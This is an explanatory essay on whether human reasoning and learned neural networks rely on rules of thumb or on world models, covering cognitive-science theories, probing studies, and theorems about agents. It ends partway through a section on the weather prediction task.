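# Is Human Reasoning Made of Rules of Thumb? People and Learned Models Compared

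## The claim that all thinking is heuristic, and the reply

A heuristic is a simple rule, such as "dark clouds mean rain", that uses part of the available information and usually gives a good answer. A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world is built and behaves, and it can be used to answer many different questions about that part, including "what if" questions. Psychologists have long argued about how much human thinking relies on each, and the argument now extends to AI. When researchers looked for a world model inside some AI systems, they found something closer to a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that together give mostly right answers but have no system connecting them.

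Critics treat AI systems' reliance on rules of thumb as a defect. Defenders often answer that people think the same way. Whether that answer works depends at least as much on facts about people as on facts about AI.

### The dispute in its everyday form

In 2025, two commenters on the discussion site Hubski argued about whether all thinking is heuristic. They were discussing a passage from *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. The passage describes a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, apparently by using many small rules that each applied to a few squares.

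usualgerman could not see the problem: "This is how all thinking actually works." The examples came from ordinary life. Low pressure meets high pressure, so rain is likely and you take an umbrella. You solve a sum by following the order of operations you learned at school. You know what tended to happen before past revolutions, so when you see it again you predict another. Even a world model, on this view, is a bag of heuristics that somebody has put together systematically. It covers more ground than the AI's rules do, but the difference is one of scale.

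kleinbl00 disagreed with some force. Human rules are general, the reply went, because people build them up over a whole life: what you learned from skipping rope and hopscotch overlaps with what you need for tai chi and ballroom dancing. Someone who knows chess can make a fair guess at how three-dimensional chess would work, and can say how chess resembles draughts. The learned model has only lists of what to do in situations like those in its training data. kleinbl00 also seized on the word "systematically". Rules that depend on one another and extend to new cases form a set, and people say "bag" precisely when there is no system. The closing illustration was a map of Manhattan recovered from a network that had learned from taxi routes. Such a network gives mostly accurate directions, kleinbl00 said, but will never arrive at the generalisation that streets nearly always cross at right angles.

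Miessler (2025) raises the same idea in *Do Humans Really Have World Models?*, pointing out that people dismiss an AI system's world model because the system only repeats descriptions it has picked up, and asking whether humans do anything else.

Two of usualgerman's examples are weaker than they look. The order of operations ignores no information and never fails if you apply it correctly, so it isn't a heuristic. The example of a world model is a religious rule book, which contains rules for how to act rather than the predictions that make something a world model in the sense relevant here. The rain and the revolutions are better examples, since in both cases people use a few observable signs to judge something they cannot observe.

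### What a learned model is, and how researchers look inside one

A learned model is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Most current ones are neural networks. *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell's June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, explains how they work. A neural network simulates layers of idealised neurons. Numbers that encode the input enter at the bottom, each layer transforms them and passes them up, and the top layer gives the output. The strengths of the connections between neurons, called weights, determine the output.

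A transformer is the type of neural network behind language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text. During training, the transformer receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights to make the true next word more probable. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a system that writes fluently. Researchers can also train a transformer on any other kind of sequence, such as game moves or street turns, so they can study one in a small world whose rules they know completely.

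Some of kleinbl00's technical remarks are wrong. kleinbl00 traces language models back to Markov chains, in which the next step depends only on the present state, and says that engineers had to add corrections manually, such as how many fingers a hand has. But a transformer uses the whole preceding stretch of text, and developers correct a language model largely by training it further, for instance on human workers' choices among several responses. The point about patchwork rules doesn't depend on these remarks.

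Training rewards right answers, however the network reaches them. Mitchell's standard example is a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like those it had trained on, but its makers then noticed that it tended to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. In their collection, the malignant lesions more often had a ruler beside them. Treating a ruler as a sign of malignancy is a heuristic, and it works well within that collection.

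A network can therefore score highly while using a rule that nobody would want, so researchers examine its internal activity. Their basic tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from that activity. If a very simple probe can recover the fact, the activity encodes it in an accessible form. The probe needs to be simple because, as Mitchell explains, a powerful enough one could work out the fact itself from a mere compressed copy of the input, and its success would not show that the network had done so.

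Even a simple probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it. To find out, researchers intervene by changing or switching off part of the network and checking whether its behaviour depends on that part. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) illustrates both steps with an experiment that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported in 2017. Their network had learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Nobody had trained it to judge mood, yet the researchers found a single neuron whose activity showed very accurately whether a review was favourable. They then held that neuron at a fixed value while the network generated text. Human readers judged the text negative when the value was zero and positive when it was one. So the neuron represented something about the reviewer, and the output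 depended on it. It still explained only a small part of the network's predictions, since a reviewer's mood seldom determines which letter comes next.

### The orrery and the epicycles

The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a small-scale model of reality in its head and use it to try out alternatives before acting. Such a model is how people know, without having tried it, not to step in front of a moving train.

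Mitchell published both parts of the essay on 13 February 2025. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* defines world models as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work". They must also capture causes and yield predictions. This rules out a complete record of past cases, which isn't compressed, and a list of things that tend to occur together, which doesn't capture causes.

Mitchell borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who ranks models by the questions they help a user answer. The lowest is a look-up table, which holds memorised answers to a fixed list of questions. With a map of the solar system, the next step up, a user can find which planet is nearest the Sun, but not where Mercury will be relative to Earth at noon tomorrow. That requires an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets. An orrery cannot show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per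 cent heavier, so that question requires a simulator that includes gravity.

The orrery also supplies Mitchell's main contrast. Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer, accounted for the planets' wanderings with epicycles, small circles whose centres travel round larger ones. With enough circles and the right settings, the scheme gives good positions. So does an orrery. Someone who saw only the predicted positions might be unable to say which of the two had produced them. Mitchell suggests that a bag of heuristics is like the epicycles: mostly accurate, but awkward to put new questions to and hard to adapt to a changed problem. (The comparison is a little unfair to Ptolemy, whose circles formed a worked-out geometrical system.)

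Some researchers define "world model" less strictly than Mitchell does. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, says that in engineering a world model predicts how an environment changes over time and how the change depends on an agent's actions. It needs to represent only what is useful for prediction and control. Li and colleagues require even less. They count a network as having a world model if it represents the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, even if it doesn't predict the effects of actions. Two researchers can therefore agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether it contains a world model. The demanding sense, which includes answering "what if" questions, is the one that matters for the dispute, because kleinbl00 says people have that kind of model.

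### Three claims that are easy to confuse

usualgerman moves quickly between three claims:

- People often use heuristics.
- People use nothing else.
- People and learned models use heuristics in the same way.

Hardly anyone denies that people often use heuristics. kleinbl00 grants it, and a large research literature supports it. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as efficient mental processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, say the mind relies on an "adaptive toolbox" of them. They argue that in an uncertain world, a mind that ignores some of the evidence can cope more robustly than one that relies on laborious general-purpose methods. Both commenters could learn from this, since both write as though more systematic reasoning were always better.

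The claim that people use only heuristics is far stronger, and no number of umbrella stories can establish it. One clear case of a person answering a new question by working through how a thing operates would count against it. usualgerman could reply that the world model in that person's head is itself a bag of heuristics. But if every possible counterexample is a bag of heuristics by definition, the claim is no longer informative about how people think.

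The defence of AI depends on the claim that people and learned models use heuristics in the same way, which doesn't follow from either of the other two claims. Even if people reason entirely by rules of thumb, their rules might be linked while the learned model's are isolated. This is roughly kleinbl00's position.

Neither commenter considers the possibility that both people and machines may have world models. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, argue that a language gives its learners abstractions that a culture has developed over generations. They argue that a sufficiently powerful system that learns from language, whether a brain or a machine, will also acquire a compressed model of the world.

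### Four questions to put to any task

kleinbl00's reply is a string of assertions, but each of its main complaints can be turned into something that researchers could check.

The complaint about Othello was that no rule applied to the whole board. So one should ask whether the rules cover the whole domain or only the parts that came up in training.

A set of rules, in kleinbl00's sense, has to be consistent, meaning that the rules never give conflicting answers to the same problem. Quanta Magazine compares a bag of heuristics to the blind men and the elephant, where one man reports a snake, another a tree and another a rope. Each report is reasonable given what the man has touched, but no single animal fits them all.

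Three-dimensional chess raises the matter of survival. Do the rules still work, or can their owner repair them, after a change in the problem?

Part of the reply is that knowledge from elsewhere in life can change the rules people use, as the examples of hopscotch and tai chi suggest. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) makes this argument most carefully. In its comparison, mathematicians explain more and more with a modest stock of ideas, which they carry by analogy from one field to another. A gifted mathematician is therefore different from a vast collection of calculators, which have many excellent procedures but cannot turn any of them into something new. On this view, the ability to easily modify and repurpose existing methods distinguishes human intelligence.

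The two sides expect different answers. usualgerman claims only a difference of scale, so most of the middle column below lists what must be true if the approach is the same.

| Question | If people and learned models use heuristics in the same way | If the reply is right |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Both have gaps; people have fewer because they have met more cases | People's rules span the domain; the model's cover fragments of it |
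| Agreement | Both hold rules that conflict | People's rules fit together; the model's conflict, and the right answer emerges only from the sum |
| Survival of change | Both get worse as the problem grows less familiar | People adapt; the model fails |
| Openness to outside knowledge | Both keep their rules for one task apart from the rest | People bring in what they know from elsewhere; the model does not |

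Every row needs evidence about people as well as models. A learned model's failure after a change supports the reply only if people succeed when they face a comparable change, and critics of AI often assume that they do. Lupyan et al. would expect a capable language model to do well on all four questions, a result that neither column allows for.

Mitchell has called for tests of much the same kind. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on Mitchell's keynote lecture at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, argues that most studies of AI report only accuracy. They seldom check whether a system gives the same answer twice, whether it copes with variations that wouldn't trouble a person, whether its skill carries over to other tests of the same ability, or how it reaches its answers. One of Mitchell's own experiments, with Martha Lewis, is a fair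 test of whether a skill survives changes to the problem. The puzzles asked, for example, what pqrs should change to if abc changes to abd. Lewis and Mitchell then reordered the alphabet, or replaced its letters with symbols, and explained the new order to the solver. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and the later GPT models in the study did substantially worse. Those models are now several generations old, so the experiment is more useful as an example of method than as evidence of what current systems can do.

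### Mitchell's own position

Mitchell, whose essay started the Hubski exchange, sides with neither commenter and suggests that humans "probably use a mix" of abstract world models and bags of heuristics. A large network has room for an enormous number of specific rules that a person could not hold. People have little working memory, think slowly, have limited energy and live in surroundings that keep changing. Mitchell guesses that these limits force people to form general models, and that machines might need similar constraints before they do the same.

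Mitchell calls the idea that people mix heuristics and world models a guess, and has since become, if anything, more skeptical of the machines. In the Yale Review essay, Mitchell acknowledges AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its help with long-standing research problems, but argues that whatever world models such systems may have "are not like ours". If people do switch between heuristics and world models, their answers to the four questions should vary from task to task, which makes a quick verdict difficult. A person who reasons from a good model of a chessboard may have only a few rules of thumb about revolutions.

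## Whether rules of thumb and a world model can be told apart

To find out whether people switch between heuristics and world models, researchers need to tell which one produced a given answer. This is harder than the exchange on Hubski suggests, because some well-known heuristics are extreme cases of full probabilistic inference, and an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model of a kind, even if it seems to act only from habit. Heuristics and world models can still be distinguished despite both results, but not by how simple their parts are.

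### The main theories of human reasoning

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon attacked the idea that a rational person surveys every option, estimates the probability and value of every outcome, and picks the option with the highest score. Nobody has the time or knowledge to do this. Simon proposed that people "satisfice", meaning they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. He called this bounded rationality and compared it to a pair of scissors, with the mind's computing power as one blade and the structure of the surroundings as the other. Later psychologists mostly focused on the mind and neglected the surroundings, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) complain in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*. Simon did not think heuristics were second best. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that he had studied with the mathematician George Polya,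 who thought heuristics indispensable for finding a proof.

Starting in the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used heuristics mainly to explain mistakes. In their best-known example, people read a description of a woman called Linda that makes her sound like a feminist. Most then say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge by resemblance and ignore how the groups are related. They kept the laws of probability as their standard of good reasoning.

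Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, rejects that standard for most of life because it suits only situations in which every possible outcome is known. Gigerenzer also disputes some of the evidence. Gigerenzer's group tried to repeat a famous Tversky and Kahneman study of how people judge the frequency of letters, and found no systematic bias. (Gigerenzer acknowledges being a party to this dispute.) Gigerenzer's rival theory is that the mind has a toolbox of simple rules, each of which works well in certain surroundings. Gigerenzer (2008) is willing to include some principles of logic and probability in the toolbox, so even a leading defender of heuristics gives little support to usualgerman's claim that people use nothing else.

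The world-model tradition descends from Craik's small-scale model of reality. Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in a 2011 review, *How to Grow a Mind*. On their account, a person considers several hypotheses about how some part of the world is organised and gives each a prior probability, which is its plausibility before the evidence comes in. Bayes's rule then combines the prior with the evidence:

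P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

A hypothesis can be an entire causal structure or system of categories, which is much richer than a list of cues. Brenden Lake and colleagues argued in 2017 that people start with intuitive theories of objects and other minds, and build new causal models by recombining parts of old ones. Some members of this school think people predict physical events by simulating them mentally.

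Marcus and Davis (2013) quote Tenenbaum's group as explaining the mind by "rational inference adapted to the structure of real-world environments", which is close to Gigerenzer's own view. But Marcus and Davis object that supporters of the group's approach tend to report the tasks on which people look rational and to choose their models after seeing the results.

Both schools think the mind fits its surroundings, but they disagree about what it contains. Suppose you believe that cities with a top football club tend to be large. On the toolbox view, that association may be all you know. On the world-model view, you also know that it holds because a large population buys more tickets, so you can work out what would happen if a billionaire funded a village team.

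### Take-the-best, worked through

Gigerenzer and Goldstein's best-known heuristic is take-the-best, a rule for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure. They tested it on the populations of German cities. The cities and numbers below are invented.

| Cue | Validity | Norburg | Sudheim |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 0.95 | no | no |
| Top-division football club | 0.85 | yes | no |
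| On the main intercity railway | 0.75 | no | yes |
| Has a university | 0.70 | no | yes |

A cue's validity is the share of its predictions that are right:

v = R / (R + W)

Here R is the number of city pairs for which the cue picks the larger city, and W is the number for which it picks the smaller. Neither includes pairs for which the cue makes no prediction. If there are 100 pairs in which only one city has a top club, and that city is the larger in 85 of them, the football cue has a validity of 0.85.

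A person using take-the-best first asks whether they have heard of both cities. If they recognise only one, they choose it, and if they recognise neither, they guess. Our reasoner recognises both, so they turn to the cue with the highest validity, which is whether a city is the capital. Neither city is, so they move on to whether it has a top football club. Norburg has one and Sudheim doesn't, so the reasoner answers "Norburg" without considering the railway or the universities. They would give the same answer if they didn't know whether Sudheim had a club, because a "yes" beats an "unknown". But if they knew only that one of the cities had no club, they would go on to the next cue.

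Under take-the-best, no number of weaker cues can outweigh a stronger one. Rules that let weaker cues add up give a different answer from the same facts. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, a 2026 paper on machine-generated theories of choice, compares take-the-best with two standard rivals of this kind. Tallying counts the cues on each side, so Sudheim wins by two to one. The weighted additive rule multiplies each cue by a weight and sums the results. If the weight is 2v − 1, which is zero for a useless cue and one for a perfect cue, Sudheim wins again, with 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 against Norburg's 0.70.

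In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's computer simulations, take-the-best matched or beat every competitor in accuracy, including multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting cues. The usual explanation is overfitting. A flexible method has to estimate many weights, and with little data it fits accidents of the sample. Parpart, Jones and Love illustrate this in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* with data on the prices of 22 houses. Take-the-best predicted new pairs of houses better than regression when both methods were trained on 20 pairs, but regression was better when they were trained on 100.

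Take-the-best is still not a world model, because a person with only the table and the rule would have to conclude that Sudheim could overtake Norburg by winning promotion.

### What chooses the rule?

Take-the-best is quick only after someone has ordered the cues by validity. Gigerenzer and Goldstein used nine cues for 83 German cities, which form 3,403 pairs, so calculating every validity takes 30,627 checks. The psychologists Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson objected in 2002 that the rule looks simple only because the hard work has already happened elsewhere. The reasoner must also know to use take-the-best rather than tallying, and know that football clubs are worth considering at all.

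The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this sort of problem refuted any theory that builds the whole mind from narrow mechanisms. He accepted that some parts of the mind are narrow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains that these parts, called modules, handle perception and language and can't draw on a person's general beliefs, which is why an optical illusion persists after you learn how it works. Fodor thought the systems that form beliefs are different, because any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other.

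Hoffenheim is a German village of a few thousand people whose team reached the top football division in 2008. The team rose with money from Dietmar Hopp, who had played for it as a boy and later co-founded the software company SAP. Anyone who knows this will ignore the football cue when judging Hoffenheim's size. But nobody would have listed the history of business software among the facts relevant to the population of German towns. Its relevance depends on other beliefs about money, loyalty and football. Clarke's *The Mind Almost Works That Way* lists relevance, simplicity, strength and centrality among the properties that troubled Fodor because they belong to a whole set of beliefs rather than to any single belief. A rule that uses only a few facts can't measure these properties. A second rule for deciding when to use the first would face the same difficulty, as would any further rule.

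Toolbox theorists have a reasonable answer to part of this. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed that people learn which strategy to use by reinforcement, so a strategy that has worked becomes more likely to be used again. That doesn't require anyone to survey all their beliefs. People can also learn a cue order from others, without computing 30,627 comparisons. Carruthers (2008), in *Simple heuristics meet massive modularity*, argues that simple heuristics also undermine philosophers' argument that thinking must happen in sealed modules because it would otherwise take forever. A search can be open to everything in memory and still stop after looking at very little of it.

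A heuristic can also come with exceptions. Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, describes one that almost everybody uses, "small changes don't matter". If Mary is in London and takes a step forward, you assume that she is still in London. You would hesitate if you knew that she lived on the city's edge. Williamson suggests that we rely on the rule until we notice a sign that it may fail. He argues that any finite reasoner, including a computer, has to do something similar because it can't constantly recheck every fact.

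This explains how thought can be fast, but not why the alarm goes off in the right places, which was Fodor's question. It may often fail to, since people overlook relevant things that they know well, and a toolbox theorist can count those lapses as evidence for their view. Fodor's argument has force only to the extent that people are good at bringing in knowledge from elsewhere, which is the fourth question the eight tasks will test.

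### Heuristics as the best use of limited time

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed a middle position, resource-rational analysis, which they set out fully in 2020. They ask which strategy a mind should use once thinking itself has a price. The best strategy h, among those that a brain could carry out, is the one that maximises

E[value of the result | h] − E[cost of thinking | h]

E is the average over the situations the person is likely to meet. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose take-the-best gets 74 per cent of city pairs right after three look-ups in memory, while weighing everything gets 76 per cent right after ten. If a right answer adds 1 point and each look-up subtracts 0.01, take-the-best scores 0.74 − 0.03 = 0.71 and weighing everything scores 0.76 − 0.10 = 0.66. If each look-up subtracts only 0.001, weighing everything wins by 0.750 to 0.737.

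Researchers who use the method first define the problem that some mental capacity solves, then list the strategies a brain could use and the time and effort each would take. They calculate the best strategy, compare it with what people do, and revise their assumptions if the two don't match. One success is the method's account of anchoring, in which people asked to estimate a quantity often start from a number they have in mind, adjust it, and stop too soon. Lieder and Griffiths showed that stopping early can be sensible, because later adjustments take as long as the first ones but improve the estimate less.

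The risk is that an inventive researcher can make any behaviour look optimal by assuming the right limit on mental resources. Some effects also don't seem to be explained by a shortage of time. When people lift a small box and a large box of equal weight, the small one feels heavier. They expect the large box to weigh more, so if they were combining that expectation with the feeling in their hands, even hastily, the large one should feel heavier. Limited resources could weaken the expectation's influence, but it is hard to see how they would reverse it.

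In the dispute about AI, running a world model can count as one of the strategies on the list. It takes more computation than a rule of thumb but can be used to answer more questions. If people use a mixture, as Mitchell guesses, they should use simple rules for familiar questions with low stakes, and turn to a model when a mistake would be serious or when no rule applies. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people choose between strategies by learning to predict, from features of a problem, how accurate and how slow each one will be, though these predictions can also be wrong.

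### Heuristics as inference with an extreme prior

Parpart and colleagues found a more surprising connection. They start with regression. For each pair of cities, code a cue as +1 if it favours the first city, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it favours neither. Put these codes in a table X, and record in a list y which city was in fact larger. Ordinary regression looks for the weights w that make the squared error ‖y − Xw‖² as small as possible. A variant called ridge regression also penalises large weights:

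minimise ‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

In Bayesian terms, the penalty expresses a prior belief that each weight is probably close to zero. The prior is a bell curve centred on zero with variance η², so a smaller η means a stronger prior. The strength of the penalty is θ = σ²/η², where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data.

Parpart and colleagues then assume that the reasoner already knows which way each cue points. Having a university may be weak evidence that a city is large, but it is never evidence that it is small. This rules out negative weights and cuts each bell curve in half. After seeing the data, the probability of a set of weights is proportional to

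exp(−‖y − Xw‖² / 2σ²) × exp(−‖w‖² / 2η²)

Now make the prior stronger and stronger by letting η shrink towards zero. All the weights shrink too. But a choice between two cities depends only on the weights' relative sizes, so we can rescale them by writing w = ηu. The expression becomes

exp(−‖y − ηXu‖² / 2σ²) × exp(−‖u‖² / 2)

As η approaches zero, ηXu vanishes and the first factor no longer depends on u, so the data no longer affect the distribution of u. That distribution is then the same half bell curve for every cue, with an average of √(2/π), or about 0.8. Every cue therefore gets the same weight, and adding up equally weighted cues is tallying.

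Take-the-best requires a different prior. Regression adjusts for overlap between cues, such as the tendency of cities with big clubs to have good railways too. The second model of Parpart and colleagues makes a separate prediction from each cue, and its prior penalises any influence of the other cues on that prediction. When the penalty becomes infinite, the other cues have no influence and each cue has a weight of 2v − 1. For Norburg and Sudheim the four predictions are 0, +0.70, −0.50 and −0.40. A reasoner who follows the largest chooses Norburg, as under take-the-best, while one who counts plus and minus signs chooses Sudheim, as under tallying. The prior therefore produces only part of take-the-best, because following the strongest prediction is a separate assumption.

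Priors of moderate strength form a continuum between ordinary regression and the heuristics. Parpart and colleagues tested the whole range on 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to promote heuristics, on topics from house prices to how long mammals sleep. A moderate prior did best on all 20. They conclude that giving information little weight is better than throwing it away, and that heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions roughly match the world.

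This is strong evidence against the claim that ignoring information is valuable in itself, but weaker evidence about people. The calculation leaves out the time and effort that thinking takes, and for Lieder and Griffiths, saving these is the whole point of a heuristic. A real learner would also have to discover how strong a prior to use. Two procedures that work differently can give identical answers, so a person who behaves like take-the-best might be following that rule or doing something more elaborate. Parpart and colleagues leave both possibilities open. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) makes the matter harder to settle by deriving take-the-best from another theory, in which the reasoner is unsure how reliable the cues are. In its numerical check, the two methods agreed in all 26,696 comparisons when the cues met a certain condition. If several theories of ideal reasoning lead to the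 same simple rule, you can't tell which theory is true of someone by seeing them use the rule.

The continuum runs from counting cues to weighing them precisely, and neither end is a world model. Even a reasoner with perfect weights couldn't tell from them that buying a football club doesn't make a town bigger. The result shows that heuristics and Bayesian inference can be the same thing, but it doesn't show whether the reasoner knows how cities work.

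### Could "it is all heuristics" be false?

A defender of the bag of heuristics might say that knowledge of how cities work is just more heuristics. In 2024, some researchers who study the insides of neural networks debated a strong form of this idea online. It held that a network contains only a bag of heuristics and needs nothing more. The researchers counted elementary logical steps, bits of arithmetic and table look-ups as heuristics, and allowed some heuristics to use the results of others.

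On that definition, the claim can hardly be false. Every computer program breaks down into logic gates that each follow a trivial rule, and a supporter of the hypothesis conceded that almost anything is a bag of heuristics if the bag can be any size. Eran Malach proved in 2023 that even a very simple kind of next-word predictor can in principle carry out any computer algorithm if it can write down intermediate steps. We therefore can't tell whether a system is just a bag of heuristics from the simplicity of its parts. Mitchell's orrery, for example, is a working model of the solar system, even though each of its gears only turns its neighbour at a fixed ratio.

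Supporters replied that their hypothesis does predict something, namely that people will be able to understand the pieces. A critic answered that people understand logic gates, but that doesn't help them understand a computer. The critic suggested adding limits to the hypothesis. For instance, each heuristic might depend on fewer than five others, influence fewer than five, take in and give out no more than 30 bits of information, and make sense without reference to more than four others in its layer. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but they are useful because someone could examine a network and find them to be wrong.

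Limits of that sort concern wiring, which nobody can yet trace in a thinking person, so a restriction on what the rules share is more useful for comparing people and machines. In a bag of rules, each rule covers its own cases and uses no common representation of the situation. The number of rules must therefore grow with the variety of cases, and changing one rule should leave the others as they were. In an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, replacing the gear that moves the Earth changes every prediction about the Earth at once, and the new predictions are still consistent with each other. Researchers can look for that pattern in a network by intervening on it, and in a person by telling them something new.

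Work on ciphers shows how much depends on such details. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is by far the most common on the internet. A language model that had only separate rules for the ciphers it had met should do best on common shifts, while one that counted through the alphabet and sometimes slipped should do best on small shifts. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4, now an old model, and found both a peak at 13 and better results on smaller shifts. They saw the second pattern as evidence of noisy reasoning. A supporter of the heuristics hypothesis thought the model might instead have small rules that turn a into b and b into c, which it can chain together only a limited number of times.

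Both explanations fit the scores. The supporter's version at least gives researchers something to look for inside the network, and it would be wrong if they found no such rules. But the word "bag" doesn't describe a set of small rules that work together for every letter and every shift very well, so the disagreement over such a set is mostly about what to call it.

### Must a capable agent have a world model?

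The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an intelligent agent does not need a model, because the world is its own best model and the agent can keep looking at it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a limit to what an agent can do without a model.

Their theorem concerns a simplified environment with a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The agent can see exactly which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and faces probabilities that never change. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. A world model here means an estimate of every such P. The agent receives goals, which can be chains of sub-goals, and n is the length of the longest chain it can handle. It may be imperfect: for every goal up to that length, its chance of success must be at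 least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can observe its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ whose error obeys

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle chains of 11 sub-goals, the estimate is within about 0.22 of the truth. With chains of 101, it is within 0.07.

The proof relies on offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot has a faulty switch that works on 30 per cent of presses. Before pressing it ten times, the robot must choose between two goals, that the switch works at most k times or that it works more than k times. When k is 0, 1 or 2, "more than k" is likelier, and when k is 3 or above, "at most k" is. A competent robot will therefore change its choice at k = 3, which shows that the switch works roughly three times in ten. Richens and colleagues recover the probability from the robot's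 choices alone, without looking inside it, and repeat the procedure for every action and state.

They also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the next moment needs no world model. It can choose perfectly even if its choices carry no information about the probabilities. According to the good-regulator theorem of 1970, anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) treats this theorem as the classical statement of the idea. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that always takes the same action would count as a model under the 1970 theorem, but not under theirs, because theirs requires success over many steps.

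The theorem establishes that the agent has information about how the world works. Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't show the agent uses a model to plan. A huge table listing a good action for every goal in every situation would pass the test, although it is neither compressed nor a model in any ordinary sense. The theorem is therefore a problem for both commenters on Hubski. If a bag of heuristics is good enough at enough things, usualgerman can't treat it as an alternative to knowing how the world works. But kleinbl00 still can't infer from a person's broad competence that their knowledge is organised as a system.

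The model also falls short of what people mean by understanding. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that the model can give the likely results of an action but cannot, in general, determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, if you press a switch gently and it fails, you can't tell whether a hard press would have worked that time just from knowing how often each kind of press works.

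### Does the theorem reach human beings?

Richens and colleagues think their theorem is relevant to people. They accept that people often generalise by using quick heuristics, but say that the ability of any agent, "natural or artificial", to generalise is limited by its ability to learn how the world works. Whether the theorem itself covers people depends on its assumptions, most of which do not hold in human life.

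People don't see the full state of their surroundings, and they don't always make the same choice in the same circumstances. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to agents with both limitations, as long as δ is below one half. Oddly, as Cifuentes acknowledges, the goals in this extension refer to hidden facts, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, it may succeed without knowing the underlying world. Many human goals are of this kind, such as getting the lights to come on, which doesn't require knowing anything about the wiring.

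The assumption that an agent is competent at every goal is more troublesome. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that it fails for a large class of imperfect agents, those that choose by looking only at the present state and the goal. Such an agent falls below any required standard, however lenient, on some sufficiently long goal. The paper instead assumes only that an agent does well on goals that depend on one particular step. The agent must then have an accurate estimate for that step, with an error of roughly 1/n plus δ, but it can be quite wrong about everything else. Working from average performance, Nayebi similarly concludes that an agent must keep track of the distinctions its tasks test, and that no theorem can show it must track any others. This is less damaging than it sounds, since a world model need not capture everything, as *An Introduction to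 World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes.

For people, the argument is strongest where they pursue long chains of goals in stable surroundings and can try again when they fail. A cook in a familiar kitchen comes fairly close to this, but a citizen wondering whether the government will fall does not, because nobody can rerun the months before a revolution and the probabilities change over time. Even the cook could be relying on either a model of how heat and ingredients behave or an enormous stock of recipes. To find out which, you would have to take away the oven or an important ingredient and see how much of the cooking the cook adjusted to suit the change.

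## Forecasting the weather

"Low pressure means rain" is a good rule of thumb. Anyone with a barometer can use it, and it is right often enough to justify carrying an umbrella. But it doesn't explain why low pressure brings rain. Near the ground, air flows in towards the centre of an area of low pressure and has to rise. As it rises it cools, and if it is moist enough, its water vapour condenses into cloud and perhaps rain. Very dry air has little vapour to condense, so the low pressure that forms over hot deserts in summer often brings no rain.

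On an ordinary morning, a person who knows only a rule of thumb for forecasting rain and a person who understands why the rule works would make the same decision about an umbrella. But only the understanding would help predict what would happen to a hurricane if all the moisture vanished from the air. Psychologists have mostly studied forecasters by giving them a set of cues and recording their answers, which makes it hard to tell whether a forecaster is using a rule or understands why it works. Scientists can go further with learned models, and they have tried removing the moisture from the simulated air.

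### Forecasting from cards

*Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* (Knowlton, Squire and Gluck, 1994), the best-known laboratory study of forecasting, used what psychologists now call the weather prediction task. A person sees one, two or three tarot cards from a set of four, predicts rain or sunshine in an imaginary city, then learns whether the prediction was right. One card goes with rain 75 per cent of the time, and another goes with sunshine 75 per cent of the time. The other two are much weaker cues, each going with one outcome 57 per cent of the time.

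Patients with amnesia improved from 50 per cent correct to about 65 per cent, at the same rate as people with normal memories. Researchers took this to mean that people learn the odds gradually, as a habit, without consciously remembering them. They also assumed that people combine the odds from all the cards shown.

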